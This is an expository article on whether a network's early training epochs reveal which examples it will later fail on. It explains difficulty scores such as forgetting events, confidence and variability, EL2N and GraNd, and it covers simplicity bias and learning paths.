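# Early training epochs and example difficulty: can they show which samples a model will later fail on?

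## How a training run records the difficulty of each example

The difficulty of a training example is how slowly or unreliably a model learns to give the right answer for it. Most models pass over their training data several times, and on each pass anyone running the training can record which examples the model gets right and how much probability it puts on the right answer. Researchers call this record the training dynamics. Many of them hold that the first few passes already separate easy examples from hard ones, and therefore show where the model will fail later. How far that holds depends on what "fail" means and on which of half a dozen or so scores one computes from the record.

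Most of this research concerns classification, the task of sorting inputs into a fixed set of classes. CIFAR-10, a dataset that turns up again and again in it, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as trucks and planes. A photograph together with its label makes one example. A neural network computes one number per class from the photograph, and a function called softmax turns those numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

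$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability. In this literature, a prediction is "correct" if it matches the label given in the dataset (the assigned label), even if that label is wrong for the photograph.

Training starts from some initial parameters, often random ones, and changes them bit by bit to lower a loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the assigned label. It comes to 0.36 when that probability is 0.7 and to 2.30 when it is 0.1. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, works through the data in small random batches. For each example $(x, y)$ in a batch $S_t$ it computes the gradient $g_t(x, y)$, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and then it moves the parameters $w$ a short step downhill:

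$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{(x,y) \in S_t} g_t(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the length of the step. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and the number of epochs used in a study is its epoch budget. Budgets differ a lot. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, train image networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, for five or six epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

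Each training step adjusts the network to lower the loss only on the examples in its own batch, so the network can start getting an example from an earlier batch wrong after it had learned to get it right. As a result, the record of a single example often shows more than one switch between wrong and right.

Good answers on the training data are little evidence that a network will do well on new examples, because training adjusted its parameters to produce those answers. Researchers therefore hold some examples out of training and test the finished network on them. An error on an example that the network did not train on is called a held-out error.

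### Four things "failure" can mean

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a truck on a brown background among the CIFAR-10 images that the network most often classified correctly and then misclassified. Suppose someone looks at the record of that photograph after five epochs and predicts that the network will fail on it. This prediction could mean at least four things.

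The claim may only be that a photograph with a high difficulty score early in training will still have a high score at the end. The test is the rank correlation between all the examples' early and final scores, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. This correlation doesn't measure whether the network makes errors at the end of training. If the network's answer for a photograph kept changing for fifty epochs, the photograph keeps its high count of changes even if every later answer is right. Many of these scores are also sums or averages over epochs, so the final score includes the early epochs and some of the agreement is automatic.

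The person may instead mean that the network will still get the photograph wrong when training stops. For large networks this is often a poor target, because they make almost no errors on their training examples by then. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy with both the true labels and the random ones. On held-out photographs it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, with training settings that nobody had tuned for them.

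So a large network can fit labels that have no connection with the pictures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that fitting ordinary labels perfectly does so little harm. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* that large models end with a training loss of practically zero, so ranking their training examples takes something subtler than final accuracy.

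Some networks don't fit their training data perfectly, which matters for short training runs. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained tumour classifiers on tissue images for 1,000 batches, or roughly ten epochs. Final training accuracy was about 90% on stained tissue and 88% on infrared images, and accuracy on the hardest training examples stayed low. Zhang and colleagues found that one network would not converge on random labels once they added a penalty on large parameters. When training stops well short of a perfect fit, there are enough final training errors to be worth predicting.

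A different claim is that the network would get the photograph wrong if the photograph had not been in the training set. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, made this precise. Draw a random training set $D$ of $n$ examples, take the example in question out if it is there, train a network $f$ on the rest, and see whether it gives the assigned label. The expected accuracy over many such draws is

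$$C_n(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[P\big(f(x; D \setminus \{(x, y)\}) = y\big)\right]$$

and its average over different sizes $n$ is the consistency score, or C-score. An ordinary chair gets the right label even from networks with small training sets, because so many other chairs resemble it. An iron throne has few relatives, and networks get it wrong even after training on large sets. By Jiang and colleagues' own estimate, the direct computation for CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion networks. They brought the number down by using each network as a trial for all the examples missing from its training set, and still trained 2,000 networks for each of nine set sizes.

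Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, call this the statistical view of difficulty. They contrast it with a learning view, which measures difficulty by how long the network trains before it gets the example right and keeps getting it right. Learning speed is measured on examples in the training set, while the C-score is measured on examples held out of it. The two measures don't have to agree by definition, so if they do, that is an empirical finding about networks and data.

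The gap between the two situations also gives a definition of memorisation, which means fitting an example's label only because that example was in the training set:

$$\text{mem}(x, y) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained with } (x, y)) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained without } (x, y))$$

If networks always classify a photograph correctly after training on it, but do so in only a fifth of the runs that leave it out, its memorisation score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. When networks fit everything they train on, the first term is 1 for every example, so the score equals the example's held-out error rate.

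Finally, our forecaster could mean that the network will make errors on *new* photographs like this one. This is different from making an error on this photograph when it is held out of training, and either can happen without the other. Suppose somebody labelled a clear photograph of a truck "plane". A network that never trained on that photograph would answer "truck", which counts as an error against the assigned label, but it would have no trouble with new photographs of trucks. The opposite case is a rare but genuine example. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports that networks memorise some training examples which significantly improve their accuracy on visually similar test examples. With such an example in the training set, a network may do well on the new photographs because it has memorised the rare one. A study's answer can also depend on how it defines "like this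 one".

### Value for training is something else again

Much of the evidence on difficulty scores comes from data pruning experiments, which test none of these four claims. In the usual procedure, described in *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026), researchers rank the training examples by a score, remove more and more of them in that order, and each time retrain the network and measure its accuracy on a test set. They do this to find out how much the examples contribute to the finished network. Each accuracy figure is for a whole group of examples and does not show whether the network gets any particular member of the group wrong.

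An example's value also depends on which other examples are in the training set, in a way that its held-out error need not. If the set contains two nearly identical photographs of an odd truck, removing either one does little harm, but removing both may hurt accuracy. The value of difficult examples also depends on how much data is kept. Liu and Han kept only the 5% of CIFAR-10 with the highest difficulty scores in each class, by the EL2N measure defined below, and got a test accuracy of 14.98%, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.52%. In the same comparison, a ranking by difficulty often performed best when half the data or more was kept. Label noise, meaning wrong labels, also changes which examples are best to remove first. Freese and Theunissen found that wrongly labelled examples tend to get high difficulty scores, so that keeping the highest-scoring examples is then about the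 worst choice.

These failures don't show that the scores misjudged difficulty. The 5% that Liu and Han kept may well have been the hardest examples in the set, even though they made a very poor training set. Likewise, successful pruning by a score is only indirect evidence that the score can identify the examples a network will get wrong.

### Scores that need a record of the run

Difficulty scores have simple definitions, but Kwok and colleagues point out that an example's score also depends on the rest of the training data, the model and the training algorithm.

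Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced confidence and variability. At the end of each epoch $e$, one computes the probability $p_i^{(e)}$ that the model gives to the assigned label of example $i$. Over $E$ epochs, confidence is the mean of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)} \qquad\qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)} - \mu_i\right)^2}$$

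The word "confidence" is a little misleading because it refers to the assigned label. A network that is 99% sure a photograph shows a truck has very low confidence, in this sense, if the assigned label is "plane". Correctness, a coarser score, is the fraction of epochs in which the prediction matched the assigned label, so with six epochs it can take only seven values.

A data map plots every example in a dataset with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. Swayamdipta and colleagues name three regions. Easy-to-learn examples, which made up most of their datasets, have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model hardly ever gives them their assigned label. Ambiguous examples have high variability. The regions have no fixed borders. To study the ambiguous examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues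 took the third of the dataset with the highest variability.

In a made-up run of four epochs, if the model gives an example's assigned label probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, confidence is 0.9 and variability is 0.07, so the example is easy to learn. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0, variability is still 0.07 but confidence is only 0.1, so the example is hard to learn. If they are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, confidence is 0.5 and variability is 0.35, so the example is ambiguous.

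Reordering those last four numbers as 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 leaves confidence and variability unchanged, because neither depends on the order of the epochs. The two examples therefore sit at the same spot on a data map. In the second order, though, the model learned the example about halfway through training and did not forget it. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe the model as "indecisive" about ambiguous examples, which fits the first order much better than the second.

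The label "ambiguous" also describes the model, and people may find the example perfectly clear. On one dataset with several human annotations per example, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators tended to agree more on examples where the model's confidence was higher, and that variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

The forgetting count of Toneva and colleagues depends on the order of correct and incorrect predictions. Let $\text{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly at step $t$, and 0 if it does not. A forgetting event happens when $\text{acc}_i^t > \text{acc}_i^{t+1}$, a change from right to wrong, and a learning event is the reverse. Checking every example after every step would take far too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked an example only when it appeared in a batch, just before the parameters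 changed. In practice, then, a forgetting event is a change from right to wrong between two consecutive presentations of the example. The count is a lower bound because the network may forget an example and relearn it between presentations.

An unforgettable example is one that the network learns at some point and never gets wrong again. Examples that the network never learns also have no forgetting events, so ranking by the number of events alone would group the hardest examples in the dataset with the easiest. Toneva and colleagues therefore put never-learned examples at the hardest end of the ranking, as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. The same problem occurs in image segmentation, where a model has to outline regions of an image. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) adapts forgetting events to this task by counting a prediction as correct when its overlap with the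 true region passes a moving threshold, and it warns that a persistently incorrect sample can have zero forgetting events.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, keep the record more evenly. After every epoch they run the whole training set through the network, without the random distortions that training often applies to images, and store a table $R$ in which $R_{i,e}$ is 1 if example $i$ was right at epoch $e$. The epoch of first learning is then

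$$e_i^* = \min\{e : R_{i,e} = 1\}$$

Checking all the examples at one point in training tests them on the same version of the network. If each example is instead checked when it is presented for training, those at the start of an epoch are tested on an older version than those at the end.

Suppose a network's predictions for an example over six epochs are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right. The example has one forgetting event, between epochs 3 and 4. Its epoch of first learning is 2, and its correctness is 4/6, or 0.67. By the definition Baldock and colleagues describe, however, the network has learned the example only from epoch 5, where the final unbroken run of right answers begins. The epoch of first learning is known as soon as it happens, but this later epoch can be confirmed only when training is over, which makes it awkward as an early signal and more suitable as a target for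 prediction.

### Scores that need a single checkpoint

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores that do without a history. GraNd, short for gradient norm, is the expected length of an example's gradient at step $t$:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t(x, y) \rVert_2$$

The expectation is over the randomness in training, mainly the initial parameters and the order of the batches. In practice, this means averaging over several runs.

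The reasoning behind it concerns a single training step. Leave example $j$ out of the step, and the parameters miss a push of size $\eta \lVert g_t(x_j, y_j) \rVert$. The loss on some other example $(x^*, y^*)$ responds to a push in proportion to its own gradient, so the omission changes the rate at which that loss falls by at most

$$\eta \,\lVert g_t(x^*, y^*) \rVert \,\lVert g_t(x_j, y_j) \rVert$$

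Only the last factor depends on $j$. In that step, an example with a short gradient can therefore have only a small effect on what the network learns about other examples. A long gradient does not guarantee a large effect, as Paul and colleagues note, because long gradients may cancel one another out. The argument also concerns only influence on training. Using it to predict later errors requires a further assumption, such as that the network tends to keep getting examples with long early gradients wrong.

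Gradients over millions of parameters are costly to compute for every example, and EL2N is a cheaper stand-in. Write the assigned label as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the assigned class and 0 everywhere else. The EL2N score is the expected length of the error vector, the predicted probabilities minus the label:

$$\text{EL2N}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(w_t, x) - y \rVert_2$$

The length of $p - y$ is linked to GraNd because, under cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient equals $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\psi_k$, where $\psi_k$ is the gradient of the network's raw output $z_k$ for class $k$. If the vectors $\psi_k$ are roughly perpendicular and about equally long for all classes and examples, the length of the sum is roughly proportional to the length of $p - y$. Paul and colleagues' results suggest that this becomes a good approximation after a few epochs.

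Suppose a network with three classes predicts the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the first class is correct, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and its length is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01} \approx 0.37$. If the third class is correct, the error vector is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and its length is $\sqrt{0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81} \approx 1.16$. The score ranges from 0, when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, when it gives a wrong class a probability of 1.

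These figures are for one network, and averaging over runs matters. Paul and colleagues averaged over ten runs. They report that gradient lengths from early in a single run did not identify important examples, and that scores from a single network did worse than averaged ones. Averaging removes some of the advantage of using early epochs, because ten runs of 20 epochs contain as much training as one run of 200.

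The paper's first version reported surprisingly good pruning results with GraNd computed at initialisation, before any training. Those results came from a software bug, and the corrected 2023 version reports that scores at initialisation do not perform well.

### The scores in use

| Score | Introduced | What one has to compute or save | Value for a hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | 2018 | right or wrong, at every presentation or epoch | many, or none if the network never learned it |
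| Epoch of first learning | 2018 | right or wrong, up to the first right answer | late |
| Correctness | 2020 | right or wrong, at every epoch | low |
| Confidence | 2020 | probability of the assigned label, at every epoch | low |
| Variability | 2020 | probability of the assigned label, at every epoch | high if ambiguous, low if hard-to-learn |
| GraNd | 2021 | gradients at one checkpoint, in several runs | high |
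| EL2N | 2021 | probabilities at one checkpoint, in several runs | high |

Recent work still uses these scores, though they are old by the field's standards. Forgetting counts and EL2N seem to have lasted best. Freese and Theunissen used both in their pruning study, counting forgetting events over 200 epochs, computing EL2N after 20, and averaging each score over ten networks. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) uses EL2N to study what happens to hard examples when several fine-tuned models are merged. Oh and colleagues combine forgetting, EL2N, average accuracy over training and four other measures, including a 2020 margin score designed to find wrong labels, into a single hardness score. GraNd is now used mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Confidence and variability have been applied to larger language models. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data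 Selection*, computed them while fine-tuning models with seven and eight billion parameters. Because the answers are strings of words, they replaced the probability of the label with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They wanted the scores for choosing training data, but random choice often did as well.

Studies compute EL2N and GraNd at different points in training and over different numbers of runs. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) computes EL2N at epoch 20, as do Kwok and colleagues. In their main comparison, Liu and Han compute it after one epoch and average it over ten short runs. When they moved it to epoch 20, it still did worse than random selection, but by a smaller margin. Oh and colleagues average it over ten checkpoints, which effectively makes it a trajectory score. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) computes its GraNd baseline at initialisation,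 three years after Paul and colleagues withdrew their results for that setting. When two studies disagree about whether EL2N or GraNd works, the first things to compare are the epoch at which each computed the score and the number of runs it used.

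## Why networks learn some examples before others

A difficulty score from the first few epochs is useful only if the order in which a network learns its examples depends on the examples, and not just on the random starting parameters or the shuffling of the batches. Linear regression, where the whole course of training can be worked out by hand, already gives a good reason to expect this dependence.

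### Linear regression by gradient descent

A linear model predicts the number $x_i \cdot w$ for an example with input vector $x_i$. Put the $n$ input vectors into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target values into a vector $y$, and take half the mean squared error as the loss. A gradient step over the whole dataset is then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top (X w_t - y)$$

Let $w^*$ be parameters with the lowest possible loss. The gradient is zero there, so $X^\top y = X^\top X w^*$. Putting this into the step and subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives

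$$w_{t+1} - w^* = (I - \eta H)(w_t - w^*), \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{n} X^\top X$$

The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that $H$ merely stretches, each by its own eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. Let $c_j$ be the part of the error $w_t - w^*$ that lies along $v_j$. One step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda_j$, whatever happens along the other directions, so after $t$ steps

$$c_j^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\lambda_j)^t \, c_j^{(0)}$$

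This is a textbook result, and the lecture slides *Optimization in Machine Learning* treat quadratic functions in general the same way. With $\eta = 0.1$, the share of the error left is:

| Eigenvalue | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Longer steps don't remove the gap between fast and slow directions. If the step length $\eta$ times a direction's eigenvalue $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the error along that direction grows instead of shrinking, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step length for all directions.

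The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the average of $(x_i \cdot v_j)^2$ over the dataset, so it is large when many examples share a pattern or when a few have it to an extreme degree. Suppose that 99 of 100 examples have the input (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and all have the target 1. The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01. Starting from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the 99 ordinary examples have about 35% of their error left after 10 steps and practically none after 100. The odd one still has 99% of its error after 10 steps and 90% after 100. It is no more complicated than the others, but the model learns it more slowly because only one example contributes to the gradient for the second parameter at each step, while 99 contribute to the gradient for the first.

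### Where deep networks differ

A network's predictions are nonlinear in its parameters, but we can treat them as linear when the parameters change only slightly. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of all the predictions with respect to all the parameters. The matrix $JJ^\top$ then replaces $H$, and each entry measures how far a training step on one example moves the prediction for another. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) summarises the theory showing that gradient descent on two-layer networks follows this linear approximation well when the network has enough parameters and training stays close to the starting point.

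The theory also helps explain why random labels take longer to fit. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) reports that true labels line up with the directions that have the largest eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all directions, including those the network learns very slowly.

In an ordinary network the comparison fails because the matrix changes during training. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) notes that it can differ at every step. A network learns its own features as it trains, so two photographs that it represents very differently in the first epoch may have similar representations by the tenth. The loss may also fall unevenly. In an attention model that *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*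 (2026) analyses, training picks up one feature at a time, strongest first, and the loss drops suddenly between plateaus. The order is the same as in linear regression, but the loss doesn't decay steadily. An example that still has a high loss at epoch five could therefore be on a plateau just before a drop.

Networks tend to fit simple patterns before complex ones, and often still prefer them at the end of training. Researchers call this simplicity bias, though studies define "simple" differently. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, describes one version in which networks first learn differences between the class averages, then correlations between inputs, and only later finer statistics. In another version, they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. The paper also raises the possibility that the bias is actually towards frequent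 patterns, and that simple patterns happen to be common in nature. The linear case fits that explanation fairly well, since complexity plays no part in it.

The bias can be extreme. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined handwritten digits to CIFAR photographs. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and using larger networks or several standard remedies didn't change that. Every example in such a training set presumably looks easy from early on, but the networks would misclassify a new picture whose digit didn't match its photograph.

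Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. On this view, a network switches from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only once there are enough examples for the better predictions to shorten the description by more than the longer rule adds. Networks trained on their partly synthetic benchmark moved through the features in the predicted order.

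### Simple patterns before memorisation

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn some examples before others by comparing real data with noise. They trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it consistently classified many examples correctly and many others incorrectly. When random noise replaced the inputs, error rates varied across examples only about as much as expected by chance. The rates varied slightly more with random labels, which Arpit and colleagues took as a sign that the network still found some shared patterns.

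After one epoch, real examples already differ reliably in difficulty, at least on average over many runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the examples that were hard after one epoch stayed hard.

In a further experiment that followed training for longer, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also tracked how complicated the network's decisions were by counting the held-out images whose predicted class flipped under a change too small for a person to notice. The count rose gradually during training, then steeply when the network began fitting the random labels.

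Adding examples increased the time a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy, much more for noise inputs than for real data. New real examples mostly repeat patterns that the network is learning anyway, whereas it has to fit each noise example separately.

These experiments compare real data with pure noise, which is an extreme contrast. The differences among correctly labelled photographs are subtler, and comparing networks with one another gives better evidence about them.

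### Do different networks learn in the same order?

If the order comes from the data, networks with different random starts should learn the same examples first. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and computed the fraction of copies that classified each example correctly at each epoch. Within a few epochs, either nearly all the copies or almost none of them classified most examples correctly. If the copies had learned independently, the fractions would have clustered around the average accuracy. As training continued, examples that nearly all the copies had got wrong became ones that nearly all got right. Held-out examples behaved the same way, and networks trained on separate parts of a training set learned a common test set in almost the same order.

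*When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) points out that some agreement is unavoidable once networks are accurate enough. Five networks with 90% accuracy must all be right on at least half of the examples, because their combined errors can cover at most the other half. At 80% accuracy, their errors could cover every example, so there may be none that all five get right. The agreement that Hacohen and colleagues saw in the early epochs, when accuracy was still low, is therefore more informative than agreement at the end.

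They also averaged each example's fraction over all epochs, as a measure of how early networks learn it, and correlated these averages between groups of networks. The correlation was 0.99 between two groups of 13 ResNet-50 copies and 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another image network. It was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much weaker network with an error rate of 45% against ResNet-50's 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the examples that AlexNet could learn, then went on to others. Because these correlations compare averages over many networks and all of training, two single runs would agree less. The figures also don't show how well the first five epochs would do alone.

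Networks learn examples in a shared order only on some kinds of data. When the labels were random, each network memorised the examples in its own order. The shared order also largely disappeared on artificial images of striped patches and on points drawn from two overlapping clouds.

An example is better described as hard for networks trained on a certain dataset than as hard in itself. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, on CIFAR-10, and the order in which it learned examples had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. When they gave AdaBoost features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, it became far more accurate, but the correlation dropped to 0.05. They also found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

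### Prediction depth

The order in which a network learns examples has a counterpart in the layers of the finished network. A deep network transforms its input layer by layer, and Baldock and colleagues measured the layer at which its answer is settled. At the input and after each layer, they found the 30 training examples whose internal representations were closest to that of the given example, and took the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer for which this class matches the network's final answer at that layer and every later one. For instance, if most of the neighbours are planes at the input and after the first layer, but trucks from the second layer on, and the network answers "truck", the prediction depth is 2.

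Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each of four image datasets and compared prediction depth, the layer at which an example's answer settles, with learning time, the point in training after which that answer stops changing. On average, answers that settled in deeper layers also settled later in training. A settled answer can be wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the network classifies an example correctly. It is also a correlation, and they tested it only on image classification.

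A photograph's depth, meaning the layer where the network settles on its answer, depends on whether the network trained on that photograph. A network that has not trained on photographs of birds flying against a blue sky mistakes the birds for planes and settles on that answer in an early layer. When it does train on these photographs, it needs many layers to connect them to other birds. Photographs of ostriches show the opposite pattern, since the network easily connects them to other birds when it trains on them but settles on an answer late when it doesn't.

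Another experiment used CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the training photographs. Early in training, the networks assigned these photographs to their original classes, and only later switched to the random labels. In the finished network, the same switch occurred between the earlier and later layers.

### The path of a single prediction

A small change to the linear toy dataset reproduces this switch. The odd example now has the input (1, 1) and the target −1, so it shares the common pattern but also has a feature of its own, and its target contradicts the other 99. The model can fit all 100 examples perfectly with $w = (1, -2)$. Starting from zero, its prediction for the odd example first climbs to 0.90 at about step 38, close to the target of its neighbours. The prediction then falls, crossing zero only at about step 695 and reaching −0.90 after 3,000 steps.

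Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, found the same detour in networks. A learning path is the sequence of probabilities that a network gives for one example during training. They began with artificial data in three classes, for which they could calculate each class's true probability given the input. For easy examples, the path went straight to the assigned label. When the assigned label was improbable given the input, the path first moved towards the true probabilities and then turned towards the label, a pattern they call a "zig-zag".

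On CIFAR-10, the raw prediction paths of hard examples were too noisy to show any pattern, and the zig-zag appeared only after Ren and colleagues smoothed the predictions with a moving average. Estimates of difficulty from a single early checkpoint are subject to the same noise.

They then changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training photographs and checked how often the network predicted the original label. The rate began at about 10%, which is chance. When validation accuracy peaked, the network predicted the original label for around 70% of the altered photographs, and the smoothed predictions matched it for over 80%. By epoch 400 the network had memorised the new labels and predicted the original for none. Only 2% of the labels were wrong, so nearly every photograph had neighbours with correct labels. In tests with far more noise, a training method that relied on the smoothed predictions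 lost its advantage, presumably because the neighbours' labels had become unreliable too.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains the detour as a contest of forces between examples. Take one training step on an example $x_u$ with label vector $y_u$, and watch the prediction for another example $x_o$. For a short step, the change in its log-probabilities is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o) \, K(x_o, x_u) \, \big(p(x_u) - y_u\big)$$

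The last factor is the error vector whose length EL2N measures, and it drives the change in the prediction. $K$ is the product of the two examples' gradients and measures how similar the examples are to the network at that point in training. $A$ adjusts for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. In Ren's demonstration with handwritten digits, one training step on a "4" also raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9, but barely changed the prediction for a 0.

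In each epoch, training on an example changes the network's prediction for it once, and training on other examples changes that prediction many more times. For example, a photograph of a truck might be mislabelled "plane" in a training set with 50 similar, correctly labelled trucks. Suppose training on each of these trucks affects the prediction for the mislabelled photograph a fifth as strongly as training on the photograph itself, given the same error. At the start, the network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every example has an error of about 0.9 on its own label. The 50 trucks together push the prediction towards "truck" with a strength of 50 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9, while the photograph's own label pushes it towards "plane" with a strength of 0.9. Once the network gives the correctly labelled trucks a probability of 0.99 for "truck", their combined push falls to 50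 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.1. The mislabelled photograph still has an error of nearly 1, so the network begins to learn its label.

This account works only if the ranking of examples by similarity stays fairly stable during training. Ren checked this on handwritten digits and found that it held for most of a run of about 1,000 epochs, but the first 30 or so were "a bit messy". The account is therefore least certain in the epochs that early scores come from. It also leaves out momentum, which most optimisers use to carry part of each step over into the next.

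Still, the account suggests that while an example's neighbours dominate early in training, the network's answer for that example is close to the one it would give if the example were not in the training set. Early scores should therefore help predict whether the network would get the example wrong if it were held out, and researchers also use them to look for wrong labels. They should be much less useful for predicting errors on the training data at the end of training, because by then the network has usually fitted the example's own label.

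### When a simple feature is nearly enough

Training doesn't always go on that long. Oh and colleagues stopped training their tumour classifiers after roughly ten epochs, when the models still got many of their hardest training samples wrong. The researchers suggest simplicity bias as an explanation.

Oh and colleagues photographed the same slices of prostate tissue in infrared, with ten channels that record the tissue's chemistry, and in ordinary colour after staining. Classifiers trained directly on the infrared images reached a test accuracy of only 76.4%, against 83.9% for real stains, although the infrared images should have been the better material. When a network converted the infrared images into convincing stained images, classifiers trained on those reached 83.2%.

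The infrared models had hardly learned to use shape or texture. Oh and colleagues distorted one kind of cue at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Colour, which in infrared means the chemical spectrum, accounted for 79% of the response and texture for 1%. After retraining on images reduced to a single average colour, the infrared models lost less than half a percentage point of test accuracy, while the stained-tissue models lost more than 20 points.

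Their explanation is that both kinds of network start with colour because it is the easiest feature to use. In stained tissue, colour separates tumours poorly, so large errors remain and the network has to learn other features. In infrared, colour alone fits over 80% of the training samples. Few samples then have errors large enough to drive the learning of new features, and the network fits some of these by extending the colour features it already has. The same thing happens in the toy dataset, where the network fits most examples early and only a small remainder continues to drive learning.

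The study tested this idea by comparing easy and hard samples. For both stained and infrared images, predictions on easy samples depended heavily on colour and coarse structure. On harder samples, the models for stained tissue relied more on texture and fine detail, but the infrared models kept relying on colour. These results fit the explanation, but the study did not track how the models' use of these cues changed during training. The dataset was also small, with 9,639 image tiles from 14 patients, and the labels came from stained slides, which may have favoured the models for stained tissue.

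The low accuracy on the hardest samples partly reflects how hardness was scored, because the score includes each sample's average accuracy over the same training run. After about ten epochs, nobody can tell a sample that the network would have learned at epoch 50 from one that it would never have learned. Removing the hardest 5% from the training set raised the infrared models' test accuracy by 2.36 points, which suggests that training on those samples did more harm than good.

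## Evidence that a few epochs are enough to rank examples

Networks that train on the same photographs learn them in much the same order, at least when the order is averaged over many networks and a whole run. A forecast requires reading that order from one network, or a handful, long before training ends. The best evidence that this is possible comes from two studies of image classification, published in 2018 and 2021. Nearly all of it concerns how well early scores predict either the same scores at the end of training or the value of the examples for training another network.

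### How repeatable forgetting is

An early measurement can predict the final ranking of examples only if that ranking is similar each time the network is trained. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on MNIST (60,000 small images of handwritten digits), permuted MNIST (the same images with the pixels of every digit rearranged in the same random way) and CIFAR-10. They trained five networks on each dataset with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the batches. The examples that all five networks learned and never forgot made up 91.7% of MNIST, 75.3% of permuted MNIST and 31.3% of CIFAR-10.

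Rearranging the pixels in MNIST removes no information, but it made the digits harder for the convolutional networks. These networks look for small local patterns, such as the bar of a 7, and the rearrangement breaks those patterns up. It would not have affected a method that ignores the positions of the pixels.

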